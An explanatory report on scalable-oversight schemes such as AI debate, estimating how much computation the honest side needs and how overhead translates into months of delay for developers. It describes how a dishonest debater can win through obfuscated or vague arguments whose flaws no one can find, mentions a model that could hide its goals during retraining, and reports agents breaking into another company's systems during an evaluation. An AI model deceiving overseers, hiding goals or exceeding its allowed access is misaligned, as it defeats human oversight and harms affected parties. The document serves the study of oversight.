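# Honest-Side Computational Efficiency in AI Oversight Schemes

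## The parties to an oversight scheme and the costs to count

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems on work their supervisors could not do, and often could not check, unaided. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their output, which works only while people can tell good output from bad. Oversight schemes try to make supervision work when people can't do this alone. In most schemes, one or more powerful AI systems argue, answer questions or break a problem into pieces before a much weaker judge, under rules meant to let the correct answer win. A scheme has honest-side computational efficiency if the party arguing for the correct answer can win under those rules with a realistic, stated amount of computation. A scheme without this property can be correct in theory and still fail in practice because that party needs more computation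 than it has.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice, and a criticism of the answer may have flaws of its own. For these tasks, they propose a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end.

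Developers might need an oversight scheme for tasks that involve long documents. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert would have to read the whole contract carefully to label a single training example.

### Who plays, and what counts as winning

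The *honest side* is the party that argues for the correct answer and follows the scheme's rules. The *dishonest side* argues for a wrong answer and may use any strategy. The *judge* is the weak party that decides. "Honest" describes a role in the game, not a particular system. Suppose one AI defends the claim that a number is prime and another attacks it. The defender is the honest side if the number is prime, and otherwise the attacker is, even when both are copies of the same model.

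Some schemes have no second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a single AI system that tries to convince a judge by answering the judge's questions. The honest side is that system when it argues for the truth, and no rival is there to expose it when it does not. The judge does not have to be a person. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

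The terms for success come from the theory of interactive proofs, protocols in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Completeness* means that if a claim is correct, a party that defends it by the rules will win. *Soundness* means that if a claim is wrong, nobody can defend it successfully, except with small probability. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras quantify both: the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Their protocol for uncertain human judgements guarantees only c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, but repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens this gap. With 101 independent repetitions, a 3/5 chance of the right verdict rises to about 98 per cent, but the honest side must then do the computation for 101 debates.

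In a debate, the two conditions are symmetric because each guarantees a win to whichever debater is honest. Neither condition by itself limits how much computation the honest debater needs, so a proof that the honest side can always win may rest on a strategy that no machine could carry out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore require, as part of the definition, that the honest debater win within a time limit, even against an opponent with unlimited time.

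### Human judgement as a black box

The classical theory of interactive proofs deals with computations whose rules are fully specified, but human judgement has no such specification. For example, the way to find out whether a study has a clear methodological flaw is to ask people. The theory of oversight therefore represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step and whose workings no one can inspect.

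Two of the best-known results about weak verifiers and strong provers, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem, fail once the computation can consult a black box, or oracle. A result *relativises* if it holds whatever the oracle contains. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be of any use to AI safety.

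The debaters consult the oracle too. When the judge asks the oracle a question, a real person answers, whereas a debater uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would answer. Only the judge's questions count as human effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count each prediction as a single step for the debater and assume it is accurate, but they concede that this may credit AI systems with too much power.

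An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n². *Exponential time* means a number of steps such as 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is too many steps for any computer. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the evidence is hard to find. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it runs for exponential time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is an example. Irving and colleagues liken P to tasks a supervisor can do directly, NP to tasks whose results a supervisor can check, and PSPACE to tasks that debate could handle in theory.

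### The running example

Growth rates leave out a good deal, so actual numbers help. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a social-science project and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. The evidence is 99 published papers, and the assumption counts as justified if most of them are correct and support it.

The same pattern can extend down several levels. An AI's research report might make one claim that rests on 99 subclaims, each of which rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, with a majority vote deciding at every level. That gives 99 claims at the first level, 9,801 at the second and 970,299 at the bottom. A person could judge any one of the bottom-level claims, such as whether a particular survey question had neutral wording, but judging all of them at five minutes each would take about forty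 years of full-time work.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| width q | number of subclaims into which each claim splits | 99 |
| depth d | number of times the splitting repeats | 3 |
| direct cost T | steps needed to work out the answer by a procedure whose every step a human could check | qᵈ = 970,299 |
| sensitivity ρ | how easily a few hidden errors among the subclaims can overturn a claim | about 4, if two thirds of the subclaims hold at each split |

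The figure for T includes one step per bottom-level judgement but not the vote-counting, which would add about one per cent if each count took one step.

T is a baseline for comparing schemes, and the AI may have used far less computation than T to reach its answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, discusses the possibility that a model learns efficient shortcuts in training that a person could not check step by step. The human-checkable version of the same reasoning might then be too long for the model to produce at all. If human thought and AI processing are both ordinary computation, one should be able to imitate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown, but even a polynomial slowdown can be too large to be practical. For example, if the human-checkable version takes the cube of the AI's own step count, an answer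 that the AI found in 1,000 steps would need a billion.

### Three costs that come apart

The judge's effort is the number of human judgements a scheme uses and the time the judge spends reading. It matters because people are slow. UK AISI lists limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The honest side's computation is the work the honest party must do to win on one question. The cost of training is what a developer spends on computing and human labels to obtain models that play their parts well. All three affect competitiveness, meaning whether a developer could use the scheme without falling behind. It is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

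A scheme that needs little effort from the judge can still require a great deal of computation from the honest side. Suppose that, in the running example, the defender writes out an answer to each of the 970,299 bottom-level claims and every vote count above them. The opponent points to one entry as wrong, and the judge checks only that entry. The scheme then needs one human judgement, which takes perhaps five minutes. Li and colleagues point out that the running time is still of order qᵈ, which they consider infeasible in most cases. An honest defender has to work out nearly a million answers, and an honest opponent who faces a false claim may have to go through just as many to find the entry to point at. Adding a fourth level to the example would increase the written answer to about 96 million entries, while the judge would still make one judgement.

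The gap can be even wider in theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists the case of realistic limits as an open problem.

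Measurements on a working system show a milder version of the same separation. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, built a single-prover scheme in which a small image classifier stood in for human judgement. As the computation under check grew from 256 oracle calls to about 67 million, the judge's own calls stayed between 74 and 80. The honest prover's running time kept growing with the computation and settled at about 60 times the time needed to carry it out. That multiple would shrink if each oracle call were a slow model evaluation instead of the fast table lookup used in the experiment, but the prover's running time would still grow with the computation.

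Training requires additional computation, because a model learns to debate over many games and the developer must run both debaters in each one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue that training needs little human judgement, because the debaters predict human answers instead of asking for them, and each game uses only the judgements that the judge requests. Their theorems do not establish how many games the models need before they play well, or whether they ever will.

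### What to ask of a scheme

A useful measure of the honest side's computation is a formula in T, q, d and ρ, or a number for a case like the one above. It should cover both defending a true claim and attacking a false one, because the two can require very different amounts of computation. The central theorem about the original debate game does not give this measure, since it concerns optimal play, the best possible strategy regardless of how much computation it requires.

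Some guarantees hold against a liar with unlimited computing power, and others only against liars limited to polynomial time. Chen and colleagues give protocols of both kinds, and the weaker guarantee allows a faster judge. An honest debater can still struggle to expose a lie when both sides have equal computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a claim into q subclaims and answers all but one of them correctly, in such a way that neither debater can feasibly locate the wrong answer. The honest opponent may know that an error exists but be unable to identify it.

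Theorems often assume that the honest side already has something it needs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend their result to problems where the AI must first come up with a solution, such as a research plan, and then justify it. The time limit on the honest debater applies only once it has the solution, so the time spent finding one isn't counted. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the defender needs a way of splitting the claim that keeps ρ low at every level, and must also be able to solve each subclaim it lists. Both assumptions are reasonable for some tasks and not for others, so anyone assessing a scheme has to decide which kind of task is involved.

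Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists and takes little compute to run. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists "exploration guarantees" among the conditions for relying on debate to reward the right behaviour, along with good human input and a solution to the problem of flaws that nobody can find. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give some mathematical support for this concern in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They drop the usual assumption that the debaters know how the judge decides, and make them learn it from verdicts on a series of questions. They construct cases in which two competing debaters cannot learn to give correct answers, although the same two would learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated.

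## How much extra cost a developer can bear

Whether an amount of computation is realistic depends on who pays for it and what their rivals pay. Training a model under an oversight scheme costs more than training the same model without one, and if the difference is large, a developer who skips oversight gets the more capable system first. Heavy computation also causes problems within training, because an honest argument that needs too much of it loses to a lie that needs little. Competition between developers sets a separate limit on the extra cost, which rough arithmetic can estimate.

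### The demand that safe methods keep up

In 2017, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, called for alignment methods that add almost no cost. By his standard, a method succeeds if the share of resources spent on alignment research and extra running costs falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. He argued that no developer can adopt a costly method alone. If alignment methods were costly, the most efficient systems would come from whoever accepted the greatest risk, and preventing that would take domestic regulation and international agreements.

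Two years later, in a comment on *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, Christiano (2019) compared AI to cars. Consumers care somewhat about safety, legislators may regulate it, and because there are only so many developers, the leaders might all pay for it if the cost is low enough. He suggested that if the leaders in AI were willing to invest in safety, the field could survive using methods that were less than fully competitive, with a larger lead allowing a larger shortfall. This limit is easier to apply than a requirement that overhead vanish, because a lead can be measured in months.

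Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would reduce capability very little. They conjectured that debaters at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, would be about as strong as AI trained without safety measures. They argued that debate does not restrict the models' internal design. AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, used neural networks whose structure was unrelated to the tree of possible Go games. This is a reason to think a strong debater could exist, but it is not an estimate of the computation needed to train one or of the computation the honest side uses on each question.

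### Training and performance competitiveness

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divided competitiveness into two parts. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could carry out the training procedure without completely losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A system might be cheap to train but need sixty times as much computation per answer as a rival, in which case few customers would choose it.

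The training test is lenient because a team has to keep only some of its lead. It also assumes that the careful team is ahead. A developer in second place has no lead to lose, and even a small overhead puts it further behind. Hubinger still does not treat safety as the only criterion. He points out that doing nothing is quite safe but leaves the world exactly as it would have been.

Hubinger applied both tests to a version of debate in which the debaters can question earlier copies of each other and inspect each other's internals. On training, he was encouraged that systems had become very strong at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft by playing against themselves. Those games can be scored without a human, but debate needs a judge. Human judging yields far less training data, so the debaters must learn more from each debate. A model that predicts human verdicts could supply the missing data, though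 he thought it might bring safety and cost problems of its own.

Hubinger bases his case for debate's performance on a theorem about NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time. By this theorem, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any such problem. He adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical advantage over schemes that reach only NP might be very small.

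In amplification, a human answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the pair's answers, and the cycle repeats. Hubinger thought this would probably be competitive to train for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. It could also fail if the models were too opaque to pass the safety inspections in his version. He notes in passing that training competitiveness depends on the model compressing what the human and the earlier model do together. Presumably a model that had to reproduce every step of their work would be too expensive to train.

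Amplification aims to reproduce the behaviour of an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so the finished system's usefulness depends on what humans can do by dividing up work. Hubinger expects amplification to be performance competitive if a suitably trained person can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. It will fall short if some important tasks require flashes of insight that no such tree can replicate.

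### Affordable and ready in time

A scheme can also fail by arriving late. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a forum post on making AI safe with roughly today's methods, distinguishes resource-competitiveness from date-competitiveness. It describes one world where developers can build safe systems as soon as unsafe ones of equal power, but at a substantially higher price, and another where safe systems cost about the same, but for a dangerous period nobody knows how to build them. The post expresses more concern about lateness than about price. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, also distinguishes performance, cost and date.

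When chips are scarce, needing more computation can delay a developer as well as cost it money. A developer that needs ten times the computation can try to buy it, but once it has bought all it can, it has to wait for its supply to grow.

The dilemma in the post's title concerns how a developer would obtain a capable debater. Training a model from scratch to win debates would give up the data and training objectives that make leading models strong. Training a leading model in the usual way and then retraining it to debate would keep the capability, but the first stage might produce a system with goals of its own, which it could hide during the second. One commenter proposed training an agent and a question-answerer together, so that the question-answerer always knows what the agent knows, and guessed that this would take only slightly more training time because the question-answerer reports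 knowledge the model already has.

A later comment in the same thread concludes that the worry about the first stage has turned out to be overstated, since language models trained to predict text probably do not act as agents with hidden aims. If that is right, retraining is the more attractive route, and overseeing it also takes much less compute. The developer runs debates only during retraining, and the rest of the work needs no extra compute.

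### Converting a cost factor into months

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics from a research organisation that tracks the field, puts the growth of computation used to train frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. Suppose a scheme multiplies the computation a developer needs for a given system by a factor F. If the developer's supply grows g-fold each year, it can afford the system after t years, where gᵗ = F. The delay in months is therefore

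12 × ln F / ln g.

With g = 5, a scheme that doubles the whole cost sets a developer back about 5 months, and one that multiplies it by ten sets the developer back about 17. A sixtyfold cost, roughly the multiple that Guan and colleagues measured for the honest prover in their rewinding experiment, means a delay of about 30 months. By the same formula, a cost increase of about 2.2 times would use up a six-month lead, and an increase of 5 times would use up a one-year lead.

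In the running example, direct computation takes T = 970,299 steps. If an unaided model reaches the same conclusion in 1,000 steps, an honest side that has to run all T steps does about 970 times as much work and is delayed by about 51 months. Each level of splitting from the fourth onward multiplies the work by 99 and adds another 34 months. Because the work grows exponentially with depth, no plausible lead is long enough to cover the delay.

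Polynomial overhead can also be ruinous. If the honest side's computation grows as the square of what an unrestricted model uses, a developer whose computing supply grows fivefold each year can only keep up with an unrestricted model whose computation grows about 2.2-fold (the square root of 5). The developer therefore falls another six months behind every year. A fixed 60-fold overhead causes a single delay of 30 months, but even that fails Christiano's 2017 standard, under which the overhead should shrink to a negligible share.

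The growth rate of training compute is uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval of four to six times a year puts the delay from a tenfold increase in compute between 15 and 20 months. Growth may also slow, which would lengthen the delay. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose duration has risen about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Without the contribution from longer runs, fivefold growth would become about 3.6-fold, and the delay would be 22 months. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly still, at 2.5-fold a year. If training compute had to keep to that pace, the delay would be 30 months.

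Other simplifications make the delay look longer than it might be. The formula leaves out improvements in algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, and what a slower developer can learn from a faster one. However, Epoch AI doubts that such learning could make up for a tenfold difference in computation. Even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved further ahead.

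### How much of the work needs oversight

The crudest assumption is that the scheme multiplies everything a developer spends on building a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of that spending goes to the runs that produce released models. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they combined estimates of the computation behind each model with the research budgets the companies disclosed when they went public. The share was 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, compared with an earlier estimate of 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

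If a scheme multiplies the cost of only a share f of the work by k, the total cost is multiplied by F = 1 + f(k − 1). The table shows the resulting delay in months at fivefold growth. The 1 per cent column is a hypothetical case in which the final run takes a tenth of the budget and the overseen stage takes a tenth of that run.

| Cost factor k on overseen work | All work overseen | 23% overseen | 10% overseen | 1% overseen |
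|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 30.5 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 3.5 |
| 970 (running example) | 51.3 | 40.3 | 34.2 | 17.7 |

Most developers could not afford a sixtyfold cost on all their work, but a team with a six-month lead could afford it on 1 per cent. The running example is unaffordable in every column. The share of work a scheme covers therefore matters most when the scheme raises costs by a moderate, bounded factor. Reducing that share cannot make a scheme affordable if its cost grows very rapidly.

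The share may well be larger than 1 per cent. A developer would have to experiment with the oversight scheme before relying on it, which would add to the extra cost. Debate would fit into reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, so a developer that expands this stage would also spend more on oversight. Denain and Wu measured spending rather than operations performed, and their error ranges are wide. Neither their breakdown nor Epoch AI's statistics give a separate figure for oversight, so the true share at any company remains a guess.

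The table leaves out the computation needed to run the system after training. Irving and colleagues designed debate so that this amount could be small, because the trained system can give its opening answer without running the debate. If a scheme requires the AI to justify each answer to its user, the AI must do the honest side's computation for every question. That extra computation counts against performance competitiveness for as long as the system is in use.

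### What developers have accepted so far

All this assumes that developers will not give up more than their lead for safety, and events in 2026 partly support that assumption. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, a condition close to Hubinger's test.

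That summer, both leading American developers paused some of their work anyway. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

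These delays are short compared with the figures in the table. At fivefold growth, a complete stop of two weeks delays a developer as much as a 6 per cent increase in computation, and one of six weeks as much as a 20 per cent increase. The actual pauses covered only part of each company's training. They also followed serious incidents, and a company may accept a single interruption after an accident more readily than a permanent increase in the cost of every model. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a developer would volunteer for a scheme that doubled its costs.

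Developers could bear more extra computation if they all agreed to it, because none would lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. If such an agreement held, developers could use a scheme that multiplies the computation for part of their training by ten or even sixty. The agreement would do little for a scheme whose honest side needs another 34 months of growth for each level of argument.

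## What the honest debater must compute in the original debate game

The 2018 debate game of Irving, Christiano and Amodei is a natural starting point for comparing how much computation the honest side needs, because many later schemes modify it. The judge does little work in this game, even when the question is very hard. But the honest debater may have to do an exponential amount of work, and the game's central theorem does not bound this work.

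### The game, move by move

The two debaters state their answers, then take turns making statements up to a fixed limit. The judge follows an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing", and the game is zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists every consideration, such as the quality of the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who drops the line of argument to propose Hawaii loses.

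The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question that must be tested in each setting. Their theorem does not measure the relative effort of lying and refuting.

### Why the game reaches PSPACE

"AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and outputs true or false. If there are no statements, H must answer the question Q on its own, and the game covers only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement x₁, she can win when some x₁ makes H(Q, x₁) true, which is the definition of NP with x₁ as the evidence.

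Now let Bob reply with x₂. Alice can win only if she has a statement that survives every reply he could make:

there exists x₁ such that for all x₂, H(Q, x₁, x₂) is true.

Each further move adds a "there exists" for Alice or a "for all" for Bob, so a debate of k moves corresponds to a formula with k alternating quantifiers. If k is fixed, the game covers one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If k can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer.

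The game cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can evaluate such a formula by trying every possible debate in turn and backtracking. It only has to store the current debate, which takes little memory, but it may have to try exponentially many debates.

The proof that debate covers everything in PSPACE works by repeated halving. A computation with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ possible states, so if it finishes, it does so within about 2ˢ steps. Alice claims that it ends in "yes" and states what its memory holds at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice gives the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. With s = 100, about 100 rounds are enough for a computation of 10³⁰ steps. But Alice must know what the memory holds after about 2⁹⁹ steps to state the first midpoint honestly. In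 general, nobody knows a much faster way to find this out than running the computation that far.

### One path through a tree of replies

A finished debate is one path through a tree of all possible debates. The judge reads only that path, but whether a move on it was good depends on the branches the debaters did not take. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, write optimal play as alternating maximums and minimums. The value of a position where Alice moves is the highest she can reach with any statement, and where Bob moves it is the lowest he can reach. Computing the value of the first move this way means working back from the ends of the debates that could follow it.

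If a debate has 10 moves with 10 options at each, there are 10 billion possible lines of play, and the judge reads one line of 10 statements. A computer that evaluated a million lines a second would need almost three hours to evaluate them all. With 20 moves it would need about three million years, while the judge would read 20 statements. If Alice already has a winning strategy, she can ignore her own alternatives, but checking that the strategy works in the 10-move game still means considering 10 replies at each of Bob's five turns, which gives 100,000 lines. A real debater choosing among sentences would have far more than 10 options.

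Choosing the opening answer is no easier. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the payoff from one answer against another is the value of the argument that would follow, so an optimal debater has to know how those arguments would end before it answers.

The honest debater does not always have to search the tree. Kovařík and Carey study a simplified debate in which each argument truthfully reveals one fact, and the judge updates on it by the rules of probability. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence about the answer, each one shifts the judge's belief (measured in log-odds) by a fixed amount, whatever came before. Suppose the 99 papers in the running example were independent evidence and each debater could cite five. There would be about 6 × 10¹⁹ possible debates, but an honest debater could play perfectly by ranking the papers and citing the five strongest on its side. The verdict could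 still be wrong, because the judge would not see the weaker papers, which might together favour the other side.

On other questions, the honest side has to do more than the liar. If the question is whether K facts all hold, and debaters can only reveal one fact at a time, the honest side has to reveal all K to prove it. The liar only has to talk about something else. Kovařík and Carey expect debates to take less time if debaters can also make high-level claims. The honest debater could then assert that all K facts hold and challenge the opponent to name one that does not. That would save K − 1 statements, but the honest debater would still need to know that the facts were true.

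### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes up to some large number x. Alice states how many there are up to x and how many up to x/2, which also fixes how many lie in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. The judge only has to add and subtract until the two disagree about a single number, and then test whether that number is prime.

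If x has 100 bits, the judge follows about 100 halvings and makes one primality check. Alice has to know the exact count. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for computing it takes on the order of 2ⁿᐟ² steps for n-bit numbers, or 2⁵⁰ here. The times below assume a billion steps a second and ignore constant factors.

| | 100-bit numbers | 200-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Halvings the judge follows | about 100 | about 200 |
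| Primality checks by the judge | 1 | 1 |
| Steps for one exact count | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ |
| Time for one exact count | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

At 100 bits, the honest side's computation is large but feasible. Doubling the length of the numbers roughly doubles the number of halvings for the judge and squares the number of steps in each count.

One count may not be enough, since Alice needs an exact figure at every midpoint. A dishonest Bob can keep challenging the upper half, which keeps the midpoints close to 2¹⁰⁰. Each midpoint may require a new count of about 2⁵⁰ steps until the disputed range is short enough to test number by number, which takes about 50 halvings. Alice could therefore need nearly two years in total on the same computer.

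Refuting a false count takes just as much computation. If Alice overstates the total by one, Bob has to know the true counts to tell which half contains the extra prime, and a good estimate will not help him. A liar can exploit this by building an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find efficiently.

When the debaters play the original game on the running example, the defender answers each of the 99 subclaims and the opponent disputes one answer. They repeat this at the next two levels, and the judge then settles the one disputed bottom-level claim. The defender states only 297 answers in total, whereas a fully written-out version has about 980,000. But each first-level answer depends on 9,801 bottom-level judgements, so unless the honest side has a shortcut, defending all 99 answers, or finding a false one among them, can take work of order T = 970,299.

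### Unlimited debaters as a deliberate simplification

Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that the models have "arbitrary computational power", so that human supervision is the only limit. They aimed to show that a weak judge need not hold back a strong model. They wrote that the complexity results "are analogies only" and that they did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. At the end of the paper, they listed unlimited debaters among the simplifications that better theory should remove.

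The assumption that debaters have unbounded computation was standard in the mathematics behind the original debate game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* traces the idea of a weak verifier judging two unbounded opponents to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981, which Feige and Kilian strengthened in 1997. It calls the assumption too strong for AI debate.

Irving and colleagues also considered whether playing the debate game might take a larger model than knowing the answer, in which case debate would produce weaker systems than ordinary training. They gave two reasons it might not. Ordinary training often needs an extra network anyway, which developers discard afterwards, and a strong model might learn to test its own answers against objections even if nobody trained it to debate. Neither reason quantifies the extra capacity.

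### Good play without a full search

A natural reply is that nobody searches the whole game tree in Go either. AlphaZero learned through self-play to judge positions and examine only promising continuations. Similarly, an honest debater does not need perfect play if it can beat a liar with similar resources.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of this on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters who could see the whole image each committed to a label, then took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six random pixels, with 59.4 per cent accuracy. Debate raised its accuracy to 88.9 per cent, so the honest debater still lost about one game in nine. For an image with 100 usable pixels, there are about 860 billion ways to reveal six in order. The debaters chose each move by sampling 10,000 continuations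 and using the judge network to score how each would end, so the honest side used about 30,000 samples for its three moves.

The result shows that the honest side can do well with a tiny fraction of a full search when games are short and the judge is a program that takes little compute and that debaters can run as often as they like. With a human judge, the debater would have to predict that person's verdict for every sample. In prime counting, a debater whose count is off by one can lose, no matter how good its general sense of the position is.

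Irving and colleagues also knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They accept that no practical system will play optimally, and hope that near-optimal debaters will be honest and only miss some arguments, but they call this "far from a solid argument".

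Without optimal play, the PSPACE result no longer applies. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 forum post that sorts safety proposals by the problems they could handle in theory, similarly notes that debate reaches a smaller class if one counts only the problems that a polynomial-time human can verify.

### Whether any machine could play optimally

Lechner and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2026. They rely on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a standard model of computation (a quantum one if necessary) can efficiently simulate any computer that could physically be built. They conclude that no AI, however capable, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system appears to solve a hard problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, they think it has probably learned regularities in the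 cases that occur in nature.

The conclusion is not certain, because nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems outside P. It also does not rule out debate on questions with structure a model can learn, and many useful questions may be of that kind. But knowing that a problem is in PSPACE is not enough to determine whether it has such structure. To find out whether an honest debater can manage some type of task, a developer has to study how hard its typical cases are, which the theorem does not address.

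Irving and colleagues suggested that an honest debater facing a question that is too hard can say that it does not know and argue that its ignorance is justified. The judge should reward this if the argument succeeds. Their worked example is a board game that might last longer than the debate. Alice claims that 100 moves will not settle the game and plays to delay the end, while Bob tries to win sooner. If both play well, this shows that the debate is too short, but not that a question takes too much computation to answer. An honest debater who cannot count the primes would need some other way to show that a confident opponent cannot count them either.

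### Stronger judging with the same debaters

Two later developments made the judge's position much stronger while leaving the debaters' computing power unlimited. The first is cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020, *Writeup*) developed after running debates between people on physics puzzles. They found that dishonest debaters avoided being caught by being vague. In one example, a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. The liar can get five by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice.

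Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the debate after that point, so it cannot adapt its answer to the current line of attack. If the liar's copy defines "between" as above 5 and up to 10, only 7 qualifies and the second claim is false. If it gives a different definition, the honest side can attack how the two ranges add up.

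Cross-examination also extends what debate can decide in theory. When a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps and its memory is too large for the judge to read, Alice can describe the midpoint only vaguely. Bob may then be unable to tell which half is wrong, because some readings of her description fit the first half and others fit the second. With cross-examination, he can ask an early copy of Alice for any single bit of the memory at any step. Consistent answers amount to a complete record of the computation, so Bob can steer the debate to a wrong step in it. If the answers are inconsistent, he can show the judge the contradiction. This raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and Hubinger based his case for debate's performance on that result.

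An honest Alice now has to answer questions about any entry in a record of 2ⁿ steps, and an honest Bob has to find one wrong step in it. For n = 100, the record has about 10³⁰ steps. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that they had mostly assumed debaters could handle exponentially large objects and find flaws in them. They called unlimited computation "unrealistic" and worried that a liar could force a draw with an argument too long for either side to understand.

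The second development, *Debate is efficient with your time*, reduces how much of a debate the judge has to read. After an ordinary debate, Alice evaluates the judge's decision procedure as a circuit of m logic gates and writes down every gate's output. Bob points to one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and then its output and two inputs, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits.

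This is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach their logarithmic bound. Their figure of around 20 bits is the logarithm of the length of a million-bit input, but the bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the number of gates in the circuit is the square of the input's length, the judge reads about 43 bits, which is still very few.

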